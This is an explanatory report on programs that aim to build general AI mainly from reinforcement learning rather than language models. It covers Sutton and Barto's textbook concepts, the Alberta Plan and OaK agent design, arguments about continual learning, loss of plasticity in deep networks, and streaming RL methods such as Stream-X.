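# Building general AI from reinforcement learning instead of language models: the programs, their case and their risks

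## What learning from experience means, and which programs count

Most companies trying to build general artificial intelligence, a system that could do nearly any task a person can, are scaling up language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict human text. A minority expects a different approach to win. Several of its leaders became known for their work in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They think a general intelligence will have to learn most of what it knows that way.

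Two advocates of building general AI from reinforcement learning (RL) are Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents that become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". The makers of language models now use RL too, so distinguishing the two camps requires some technical concepts.

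### The parts of a learning agent

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, explains the parts of RL with a robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent registers a state, here only whether its battery is high or low, and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. Nobody shows the robot the right action, which distinguishes RL from supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that include the correct answer.

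Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as letters. For example, suppose a search collects three cans and a wait collects one. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high three times in four and low otherwise. A search that starts on a low battery drains it half the time, and then the robot collects no cans and gets the reward of −3.

The robot's aim is to maximize its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

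Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.8, a can that arrives one step later counts for 0.8 of a can, and one that arrives two steps later counts for 0.64. If the robot searches twice, recharges and searches again, its rewards are 3, 3, 0 and 3, and those four steps contribute 3 + 2.4 + 0 + 1.54, or about 6.9. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops. At the same γ, one can per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

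A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. For that policy the two values depend on each other:

V(high) = 3 + 0.8 × [0.75 × V(high) + 0.25 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.8 × V(high)

The solution is V(high) = 12.5 and V(low) = 10. Now suppose the robot deviates from the policy once, when its battery is low, and then returns to it.

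| Action on a low battery | Reward at once | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 |
| Search | 3 or −3, at even odds | half of (3 + 0.8 × 10) plus half of (−3 + 0.8 × 12.5) = 9 |

Recharging earns no cans but is still the best choice, which is why an agent should choose by value rather than immediate reward. A robot that always searched would do worse from either state, with values of 11.25 and 7.5.

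Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They warn that the signal must be chosen carefully, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take pieces and lose the game.

The robot, of course, does not start out with the probabilities, so it cannot solve the equations above. It has to estimate values from what happens to it, and the usual tool for this is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

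V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

S is the state the agent left, S′ the state it reached, R the reward it received on the way, and α a step size that sets how far one experience can move the estimate. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Suppose the robot's current estimates are 10 for a high battery and 5 for a low one, with α = 0.1. It searches, collects three cans, and the battery stays high. The better-informed estimate is 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the error is +1 and V(high) rises from 10 to 10.1. If the battery had dropped to low, the better-informed estimate would have been 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, the error −3, and V(high) would have fallen to 9.7, further from the true 12.5. Single updates are noisy, and each relies on another estimate that is itself wrong, but with small steps and many visits the estimates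 settle close to the true values.

Temporal-difference learning lets a program learn before the outcome is known. The textbook's chapter on the method, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, gives the example of a driver who leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, gets stuck behind a truck, and takes 23. A learner that waits for the final result discovers its eight-minute error only when the driver gets home. A temporal-difference learner adjusts its estimate along the way. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver is behind the truck and expects to need another ten, so the original estimate should apparently have been nearer 20. With a step size of one half, the learner immediately raises it from 15 to 17.5. This matters a great deal for an agent meant to run for years, because it has no final result to wait for.

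The agent also has to explore, because a robot that has never recharged has no reliable estimate of what recharging is worth. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to and lets them plan. A robot with such a model could work out, without repeatedly draining its battery, that searching on a low battery often ends in a rescue.

### How a language model comes by its knowledge

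Many researchers once expected general AI to take the form of an RL agent. Sutton's original paper on temporal-difference learning traces the method's earliest use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Later programs used RL to reach or pass human level at backgammon, Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II. As late as 2022, in a McGill University lecture titled *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, Precup called RL "a very natural formulation of learning for intelligence". But all the game successes took place in simulators with one clear reward, and Silver and Sutton concede that the agents never carried over to open-ended problems. Language models could handle such problems because human text contains examples of an enormous range of tasks. The field largely dropped learning from experience and turned to language models.

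Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Over trillions of fragments, the weights come to store much of what the writers knew. As in supervised learning, the correct answer is always given, here by the text itself. The network's predictions never change what comes next, so it takes no actions with consequences.

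Developers then refine the model, and they use RL at this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and their preferences become the reward. More recently, developers have added RL on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code that either runs or fails. Silver and Sutton quote the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on how a model trained this way discovered "advanced problem-solving strategies" that nobody had taught it. The developer then releases the model and usually stops changing its weights.

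Sutton calls everything up to a system's release "design time" and the period in which it acts in the world "run time." He complains, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, that today's models get their knowledge at design time instead of discovering it. He wants nearly the reverse. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, he described his goal as an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world" when it starts. All the components of OaK, his design for such an agent, learn continually, according to the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*.

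In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the interviewer put it to Sutton that chatbots store memories of their users and pick things up within a conversation. Sutton answered that "their weights never change". His former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, explained that new context changes the model's state, and so its next prediction, but not what it has learned. A year earlier, Silver and Sutton had used a broader definition. A footnote to their essay counts adaptation "by any means" as RL, including adaptation to feedback within the context. That definition seems right, and it weakens the claim that language models learn nothing at run time. But a frozen model still cannot build new concepts into its weights from what it encounters in use. Javed contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their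 limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet.

RL does not supply this ability automatically either. A 2026 McGill University lecture, *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, separates standard RL, "learning as solving", from continual RL, "learning as endless adaptation". A standard RL system works on a fixed problem until it has a good policy, and its makers can then freeze it as they would a chatbot. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder problem, in which the system must learn online from an unending stream of tasks, keep its old skills, and adjust quickly when the world changes. Sutton acknowledged at the National University of Singapore that most existing RL algorithms still cannot learn continually, NUS News reported in *Experience beats knowledge*.

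### Where the line falls

An RL-first program is an effort to build general AI whose main source of knowledge is the agent's own experience, meaning acting and learning from the reward that follows, rather than human text. Learning at run time is a separate property, though Sutton treats it as central. For example, the coding company Cursor updates the weights of Tab, its autocomplete model, with batches of data from its users. Javed accepts this as continual learning, though a wasteful kind, but it does not make Tab an RL-first program.

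Four efforts clearly qualify:

- Sutton's research group at Alberta
- Oak Lab
- Keen Technologies, the company of the game programmer John Carmack
- Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver left DeepMind to found, as a personal blog post, *Learning from Experience* (2026), relates

A program can use human data and still count. Javed said on the podcast that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards, and he expects agents to learn from contact with human culture. Silver and Sutton similarly point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are a large part of that experience. The test therefore has to be where most of an agent's knowledge comes from, which is a matter of degree, rather than whether human words ever reach it.

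AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, meets the experience half of the test as clearly as any system has, and it found strategies that changed how people play both games. It doesn't count because it was never general. Its designers supplied the rules, so it could look ahead without error, and winning is an unambiguous reward. Sutton made much the same point on the podcast, saying that planning works in games because "we know the model", and that his field has no real case of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. The second claim goes too far, since DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model of the games it played and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend. AlphaZero is best seen as the strongest evidence the RL-first camp has, and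 as an ancestor of its programs.

AlphaProof is the hardest case to classify. DeepMind put RL on top of a language model and applied it to formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, the system started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The generated proofs don't necessarily hold a thousand times the knowledge of the human ones, and without the human proofs to start from, the search might have failed. AlphaProof doesn't count as an RL-first program here because it does only mathematics. But a laboratory that started from a language model and then got most of the system's abilities from experience across many fields would be running an RL-first program,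 whatever it called it. Silver and Sutton seem to agree, since they cite AlphaProof as a sign that the change may already have begun among language models.

For now, a chatbot refined by RL does not count as a program that learns from experience. Most of what it knows came from text, and much of its reward comes from people who judge an answer without seeing its consequences. Silver and Sutton illustrate the difference with a cake. An expert can rate the recipe, or somebody can bake the cake and report how it tasted, and only the second reward depends on the result. They argue that a program trained on the expert's ratings cannot discover a recipe better than the expert can recognize. Rewards from running code also depend on results, so this classification is least certain for models that developers train heavily on checkable tasks. Outsiders will find it hard to measure how much of such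 a model's skill came from text and how much from RL.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, left Meta to build a laboratory around world models. He rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence about as firmly as Sutton does, so people often group the two together. But the systems he proposes learn mainly by predicting what they observe, especially video, and then plan toward set goals, with RL playing a minor part at most. Like a chatbot, and unlike the can-collecting robot, a model trained on recorded video learns to predict a record that someone else's actions produced. LeCun's laboratory therefore does not count here. Active inference agents do learn from their own actions, and they are excluded only because they minimize surprise instead of maximizing reward.

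## The Alberta Plan and the OaK agent design

Sutton's group in Alberta has published probably the most explicit account of how to build an RL-first agent. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps of basic research for the following five to ten years. The eleventh step is an agent design called Oak, which Sutton has presented since 2025 as OaK, short for "options and knowledge".

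The designer of the textbook's can-collecting robot decided in advance that the battery has two levels and that "recharge" is one of three things the robot can do. An agent built according to the Alberta Plan would start without either idea. Such an agent might control a similar robot with a camera, a battery gauge, wheels and a gripper in an office building that has a charging dock. When the robot rolls past the dock, some pixels turn green, but nothing inside the robot represents a dock yet. The plan is an attempt to explain how the robot could learn to drive to the dock on purpose.

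### One stream of experience

The plan keeps the textbook's loop of action and reward, except that the robot receives an observation instead of a state. The observation is whatever the sensors deliver, and Sutton and colleagues don't expect it to give a complete picture of the world. The agent learns only from actions, observations and rewards, without labeled pictures of docks or a floor plan. Sutton and colleagues accept that human help can improve an AI in many ways, but they give it low priority because they think such methods usually fail to scale with computing power.

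Their second commitment is "temporal uniformity", which means the same algorithms run at every moment of the agent's life, with no separate training phase. If the agent learns, it learns on every step, and any procedure for inventing new concepts also runs on every step. The agent may learn more slowly about things that seem stable, provided it can speed up again when they change. Sutton and colleagues defend uniformity partly as a discipline, since it leaves fewer design choices open, but they admit that departing from it may sometimes be better.

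The base agent, their starting point for all later designs, has four parts:

- Perception turns the history of observations into a state, the agent's running summary of its situation. The robot can't see the dock from the third floor, so its state has to carry the memory of having passed it.
- The reactive policies choose actions quickly. One of them aims at reward, and others may aim at different things.
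- The value functions, one for each policy, guide how that policy changes.
- The transition model is the agent's world model.

Perception, policies and value functions have to run on every step. Planning with the model runs in the background whenever there is spare computing time. For example, a robot about to hit a chair needs to brake at once and work out a better route afterwards.

### Does a big world mean that learning can never stop?

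Sutton's reason for not freezing the robot once it does its job well is the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed published in 2024. As quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The robot's knowledge is therefore approximate, and a good approximation for this month's circumstances may be a poor one for next month's. Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers don't remove the problem, because the world grows more complex along with them. Other minds are the clearest example of something an agent can't model exactly. According to The Tech, Sutton said at MIT that even if one ignores the physical world, modeling other people is intractable because their minds are as complex as one's own.

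The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion that learning must be continual also depends on which parts of the world the agent needs at a given time. Suppose the building has 1,000 rooms on twenty floors, nothing in it ever changes, and the robot can remember 50 rooms. If the robot works on one floor per week, it should keep replacing the old floor's map with the new one, because a map frozen after the first floor would be useful only one week in twenty, or 5% of the time. Now suppose that cans turn up in random rooms all over the building. A frozen map and a constantly revised one would each cover 5% of trips, so further learning gains nothing, even though the world is just as big and the robot just as small.

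Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that the best policy can stop changing if an agent's whole history is equally informative about the future. In that case, replacing old information with new may be no better than ignoring the new. They reply that such environments "do not reflect reality". That is probably true of offices and most of life, but it adds a claim about how the world is arranged to the claim about its size.

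Their formal version makes it easier to see what the argument establishes. They write Uₜ for everything the agent retains at time t and Xₜ for what it observes. The world counts as non-stationary for that agent if new observations never stop carrying information about the future that the agent lacks:

I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ₊₂, Xₜ₊₃, … | Uₜ) > 0, however large t becomes

Here I( ; | ) measures how much one thing reveals about another, given what the agent already has. Kumar and colleagues split the agent's prediction error into "forgetting", the useful information it had and dropped, and "implasticity", the useful information it failed to take in. An agent that stops learning in such a world has error from implasticity permanently. An agent that keeps learning has error from forgetting, and their result doesn't show that this error is always smaller. In the example with random rooms, the two errors are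 equal.

The argument also doesn't show which part of the agent has to change. Uₜ includes anything that carries over from one step to the next, whether notes in a file or weights in a network. By this definition, a system with frozen weights is still learning if it keeps revising its notes. Sutton and Javed therefore need a separate reason to insist on changing the weights.

The updating also doesn't have to be constant. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) describe a predictor of electricity prices that trains a new network from scratch at the end of each month on the previous twelve months of data. They think this is wasteful because each new model discards the computation spent on the old ones, and they point out that the predictor can never acquire a skill that takes more than a year of data to learn. These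 are good objections, but they concern computation and speed. A robot retrained this way would still adapt. If someone moved its dock on the second of the month, it would drive to the wrong place until the next retraining about four weeks later.

Some researchers reject the idea that an agent must be far too small to model its world. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, different neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the big world hypothesis. If the Platonic hypothesis holds, an agent trained in a rich enough simulator should carry over to the real world without further learning. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because an agent could learn how buildings and batteries work in general and still have to find out where its charging dock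 is today. But that would support using a frozen network with a good memory more than it would support Sutton's case for continual learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to reach the conclusion without imposing a size limit by hand. They treat the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern within Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbors. Such an agent is always smaller than its world, however much it grows. They show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but they measure this by "interactivity" instead of reward. In practice, interactivity is how much continued learning lowers the agent's prediction error compared with a baseline that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops can hardly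 score well. The paper clearly defines a problem in which continual learning is necessary, but it doesn't show that our robot would collect fewer cans without it.

### What a continual learner should aim for

There are several formal definitions of continual RL. David Abel and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that starts from a fixed set of policies and treats learning as a search through that set. A problem is continual if the best agents never finish searching. Kumar and colleagues' 2023 monograph builds the definition around the objective instead. The agent should maximize its average reward over an endless life,

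(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T, as T grows without limit,

subject to a limit on computation. This seems the more useful definition, because it doesn't assume that learning must go on. It lets that follow wherever adapting pays, and the monograph argues that under tight limits it can pay even in a world that never changes. Forgetting also loses some of its bad name. If the robot forgets a floor it will never visit again, its average reward doesn't suffer.

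Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four standard foundations of RL work against continual learning. The first is modeling the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, usually with the added assumption that the agent can always recover from its actions. The second is looking for a fixed product, such as an optimal policy. The third is scoring that product by its expected sum of rewards, and the fourth is testing on problems that restart, such as Atari games. These foundations support one another, since a best fixed policy needs a repeatable world and a game that restarts provides one.

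The textbook robot had nothing left to learn once it had found its best policy. Researchers who compare algorithms on problems where learning can finish like this will never see a benefit from continual learning.

Bowling and Elelimy would let the next observation depend on everything that has happened so far. They would judge the agent by its behavior throughout its life, with all past experience as training and all future experience as the test. As the measure they propose "hindsight rationality". Take some systematic change φ to the agent's behavior, for instance "always recharge below 30%". At each moment t of the agent's actual life, compare what it would expect to earn from there with the change and without it, then average the differences:

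regret(φ) = average over t of [expected return from t with φ − expected return from t without φ]

Returns here are discounted as before. If the 30% rule would have brought the robot 0.4 more cans, averaged over the moments it experienced, its regret for that rule is 0.4. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of such changes if its regret for each of them shrinks to zero. The definition requires almost no assumptions about the world.

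Bowling and Elelimy answer the objection that nobody can know what the other behavior would have earned. If the robot acts with enough randomness, its record includes actions that the rule would also have chosen, and reweighting them gives an unbiased estimate. A harder problem is that the comparison always starts from situations the agent got into. A robot that drove down a staircase on its first day and got stuck at the bottom would have almost no regret, because no rule could earn it any cans from there. They accept that their measure can't rank agents in general and that leaderboards may have to go on using expected return. This is a serious gap for a research program that needs to measure its progress. They also see a need for benchmarks that don't restart, but they don't offer any.

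### The twelve steps

Sutton and colleagues ordered the steps so that researchers would meet the hard problems early, in their simplest form. They expected researchers to start at any step and to work on several at once. In the table, a "feature" is any signal the agent computes from what it senses, such as "green light in view".

| Steps | What the researchers would build | What the robot could then do |
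|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Supervised learning that never stops, first with given features and then with features the learner makes | Predict battery drain from wheel speed, then discover that carpet matters |
| 3–4 | The same for predictions over time and for choosing actions | Predict the charge left at the end of a corridor and steer accordingly |
| 5–7 | Learning and planning for average reward, on tasks without an end | Weigh a detour against the cans it normally collects in that time |
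| 8–9 | A first complete prototype with a model that looks one step ahead, and control over what to plan about | Concentrate its planning on situations that lead to an empty battery |
| 10–11 | Prototypes that invent their own skills, ending in Oak | Learn "go to the dock", and drop it if it stops being useful |
| 12 | An agent that makes a person or another agent more capable | Tell a human cleaner where the cans are |

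Step 1 looks almost trivial. The learner predicts a number from a few inputs, and the right answer drifts over time. Say the robot predicts that each meter of travel costs 2 units of charge, and then a worn bearing raises the true cost to 3. After every meter it corrects its estimate as in temporal-difference learning, with step size α:

w ← w + α(3 − w)

With α = 0.1 the estimate goes from 2 to 2.1 to 2.19, and after ten meters it is about 2.65. If the robot had been shrinking α over the years, as one does to converge on a fixed answer, the estimate would hardly have changed. So the learner has to set its own step sizes, ideally a separate one for each weight. In 2022, "The Alberta Plan for AI Research" said that essential questions about this setting, a single linear unit, still had no definitive answers.

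Bowling and Elelimy's critique applies to parts of the Alberta Plan, which Bowling helped write. Steps 5 to 7 use average reward, and the usual theory of average reward assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### From a green light to a plan

OaK is meant to let the agent build its own concepts and skills, one on top of another, for as long as it has computing power. Sutton's NeurIPS abstract describes this process as "a five-step progression". All five steps run in parallel, and each feeds the next.

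The agent starts by constructing a feature from two signals the robot already has, "green light close" and "battery gauge rising". The new feature is high only when the robot is on the dock. The agent ranks its features by how useful they are for learning and planning, and this one should rank high because a full battery predicts many more cans.

The agent then sets itself the subtask of reaching a situation where the feature is high. The subtask still counts ordinary reward, so the robot has reason to pick up cans along the way. No one told the robot that docks matter. The Tech reported that Sutton illustrated this stage at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, and said that the agent has to create its own subproblems because no designer can build them all in.

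The agent learns an option by working on the subtask. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here the behavior is "head for the green light" and the rule is "stop when docked". The robot can learn much of this while doing other things. Every time it chases a can past the dock, it gathers experience of moving toward or away from the dock.

Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when the option ends and how much reward it will have collected by then, but not the wheel movements in between. Such models are the "knowledge" in OaK's name.

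Finally, the agent plans with the model. Suppose the robot normally collects 0.1 cans per step, so any activity has to make up for the cans it would otherwise have collected in that time. The model predicts that going to the dock will take 40 steps, yield 2 cans, and leave the robot in a situation worth 10 cans more than usual. It predicts that searching the current room will take 30 steps, yield 4 cans, and leave the robot with a weaker battery, in a situation worth 4 cans more than usual.

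Go to the dock: 2 − (40 × 0.1) + 10 = 8

Search the room: 4 − (30 × 0.1) + 4 = 5

The robot goes to the dock. A planner that looked ahead one wheel movement at a time would have to chain 40 uncertain predictions to reach the same decision. If somebody moves the dock so that the trip takes 90 steps, the robot's model adjusts after a few trips. The first line then becomes 2 − 9 + 10 = 3, and the robot searches first.

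In the Alberta Plan, Step 10 covers the four stages from subtask to planning. OaK adds feedback from planning about what is worth keeping. If the building's owner installs charging under every floor, the robot's model of "go to the dock" will stop being useful in planning. The agent should then delete the model, along with its option and subtask, to make room for another feature. The agent also builds new features from those that prove useful. A robot that can predict its trips to the dock could construct the feature "close enough to make it back", which is more abstract than a green light.

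Step 11 also includes an "option keyboard" for combining skills. The agent can call up several subtasks at once with different strengths, like a chord, for example "on the dock" together with "corridor in view". In one version it blends the options it already has for each subtask, and in the other it treats the combination as a new problem and learns an option for it. Sutton believes the core of such an architecture could fit into about five pages of code.

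### How much of it exists

The later stages of the loop rest on the oldest research. Sutton, Precup and Satinder Singh published the theory of options in 1999, and a 2022 paper by Sutton and others covers the steps from subtask to planning. Even so, the Alberta Plan called learning a world model from given options "conceptually clear" but still challenging and underexplored, and said that planning with approximate models over long stretches of time was not well understood. It described perception as the least understood part.

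AgentOWL, presented in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026), comes close to some of OaK's later stages. It learns options together with an abstract model of what they achieve. The paper tests it on Atari games including Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to reach a key. In one experiment, the researchers kept the trained agent's model, reset all its options to random weights, and then trained it only to reach the key. The options that led to the key improved and the irrelevant ones did not, so a reward for the final goal alone was enough to retrain the useful skills. AgentOWL is thus evidence for the later part of OaK's loop, but it gets its subgoals from a language model trained on human text, whereas Sutton wants an agent to find its own. Without the language model's suggestions, the agent generally needed more data to master the same number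 of options, and often mastered fewer.

OaK's method for finding useful features is still mostly a design. With 1,000 existing features there are 499,500 possible pairs, and nearly all of them are useless, so the robot needs a good way to guess that "green light close" and "gauge rising" belong together. In his MIT lecture, Sutton named making new features from old ones and reliable continual learning as the two technical problems that researchers have to solve before anyone can implement OaK. The year before, at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, he rated his progress on eight parallel processes from "Seems done" to "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", according to a summary by the blogger galtay.

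It is hard to say which of the twelve steps the work has reached, because they were meant to overlap, but the main obstacle is in the early ones. Sutton said in May 2026 that the lack of reliable continual learning, which Steps 1 to 4 were supposed to settle first, is "the principal reason" he can't show large-scale examples of OaK. In a test that Lewandowski and colleagues derived from their own theory, standard nonlinear deep networks also struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew. Researchers are also still working out how to pose the problem. Sutton, Javed and Elelimy were among the organizers of *RL in Big Worlds*, a workshop planned for Montreal in August 2026, whose call for papers expressed the hope of "one day" enabling agents to learn while in use.

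The plan's original schedule ends between 2027 and 2032. Whether that is realistic depends largely on why ordinary deep networks fail when they have to keep learning, and Sutton's statements about this vary. At MIT he said that conventional deep learning can "fail catastrophically", either because the network forgets old things or because it loses the ability to learn new ones, and that the field doesn't have the solution yet. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his podcast appearance the same year, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

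## Why networks stop learning, and the proposed cures

Sutton's two statements are easier to reconcile if the two failures he described at MIT are kept separate. In catastrophic forgetting, new learning overwrites old. Suppose the can-collecting robot learns the third floor and then works on the fourth for a month. The same weights store both floors, so each correction made on the fourth damages what the robot learned about the third, and it gets lost when it goes back. Loss of plasticity instead harms future learning. The robot never learns its hundredth floor as well as its first, even though the hundredth is no harder.

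A cure for forgetting may do nothing for loss of plasticity, and vice versa. Freezing every weight, which is roughly what chatbot makers do, prevents forgetting completely but leaves no plasticity. Researchers first saw forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Loss of plasticity got much less attention until a group at Alberta that included Sutton tested it at length.

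### Two thousand small tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The researchers paired the 1,000 kinds at random, so the tasks didn't get harder over time. They never tested the network on old pairs, so forgetting couldn't lower its score directly. If the score fell steadily, the network was getting worse at learning.

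The network's accuracy fell as it learned more tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes training the network on each task with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then testing it on 200 new ones. It classified 89% correctly on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would score 50%, so the network had lost nearly a third of its margin over chance. A linear network, which only adds up weighted pixels and builds no features of its own, also scores about 77%, so after 2,000 tasks the extra layers gave the network almost no advantage. The step size affected when the decline started, but the network ended near or below the linear score at every step size tested.

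The researchers reset the network's output weights whenever the task changed, which is artificial because an agent in the world would have to detect the change itself. They therefore ran another test with no signal that the task had changed. For each of up to 800 tasks, they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way and showed each image once. Networks still lost plasticity, across a range of network sizes and rates of task change.

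The loss was milder in a larger network of 18 layers, which learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a copy trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 kinds, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% below the copy's.

For RL-first programs, the most worrying result came from a simulated ant that learned to walk using PPO, a standard deep RL algorithm. In a version where the floor never changed, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An RL agent's behavior determines what it experiences, so its data keep changing as it improves, even if the world stays the same.

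The researchers found that many units in these networks had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output, and that the others had become increasingly redundant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted inputs sum to less than zero. Such a unit can go dormant if training pushes that sum below zero for every input it receives. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the error, so gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, leaves them unchanged.

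### Replacing the units that do nothing

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error so that gradient descent can correct it. Before training, the designer sets the weights to small random numbers. Sutton's diagnosis, which he repeated on Sequoia Capital's podcast, is that training gradually uses up the variety in those random numbers. Continual backpropagation, the Alberta group's remedy, keeps adding more. On every example it does the following:

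1. It corrects all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It scores each hidden unit by how useful it is to the network.
3. It selects a tiny fraction of the units with the lowest scores.
4. It gives those units fresh random weights, much like those at the start of training.

If a layer has 1,000 units and the algorithm replaces 1/100,000 of them per example, it replaces one unit every hundred examples. A new unit whose outgoing weights start at zero doesn't change what the network already computes. The algorithm then has to exempt that unit from replacement for a while, because it will appear useless until gradient descent has built up those weights.

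On the image pairs, continual backpropagation did best of all the methods the group tried, with no sign of decline. It also eliminated the 18-layer network's loss of learning ability. On the ant problem, where the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, it largely preserved the ant's ability to relearn how to walk. But there they had to combine it with mild L2 regularization, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, because the results otherwise depended heavily on the parameter settings.

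Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning requires a random component. Their data only partly support this. L2 regularization has no random component, yet a network using it alone kept improving on the image pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. The ant experiment supports them better, since L2 alone kept the network's weights so small that it couldn't commit to good behavior. Random replacement seems to be a good cure, but they haven't shown that it is the only one.

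Later researchers have mostly accepted that the loss happens but disagreed about its cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers on dormant units, on the curvature of the error surface, and on "spectral collapse", a loss of useful directions in that curvature. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the loss to nonlinearity, with theory and experiments showing that deep networks keep their plasticity if every layer is linear. Such networks can't represent anything complicated, so a designer has to trade plasticity against the ability to represent complicated things.

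Researchers disagree about whether normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, helps the network keep learning. Dohare and colleagues found that it worsened the loss of learning ability. Others have since reported that one form, layer normalization, protects against this loss, and the most successful method for learning from a stream of data uses layer normalization.

### Learning without a replay buffer

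Most deep RL programs store their experience in a replay buffer, often a million steps long, and train on random batches from it instead of learning from each step as it happens. When the robot rolls down a corridor, it sees hundreds of nearly identical images, and a network that corrected itself after each one would tune itself to corridors. A random batch mixes corridors with offices and docks, and averages out freak events. In streaming RL, the agent learns without a buffer, updating its weights after each step and then discarding the experience.

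Streaming learning has usually failed in deep networks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) cut the buffers of three standard algorithms to a single step and also tried two classic streaming methods with deep networks. It tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, scoring each result from 0 for random play to 1 for the best average that any method reached on that task. The median scores of all five stayed close to 0, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task.

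Their own method, Stream-X, makes three kinds of change. It rescales observations and rewards by their running averages and spread. It uses layer normalization and starts with most connections at zero, so that one update disturbs fewer of the others. It also limits how far any single experience can move a weight. If u is the change that ordinary learning would propose for a weight, Stream-X keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent change and divides by it:

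v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + α u / v

(The full version adds a tiny constant to v to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose proposed changes are usually about 1, and then the robot hits a door, producing a change of 50. The record jumps to 50 and the weight moves by α, the same as for a change of 1 when the record was 1. The drawback is that ordinary changes then move the weight by only about α/50 until the record fades.

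Stream-X often matched the methods that use replay, with each of its algorithms keeping one setting across all its tasks. It also suits devices with too little memory for a large replay buffer. It learned the video game Pong from the pixels on a microcontroller with 512 KB of working memory, while a buffer of a million of the game's small frames would take about a gigabyte. Over a run of 500,000 steps, it won about 45% of its games in the first 50,000 steps and about 97% in the last 50,000.

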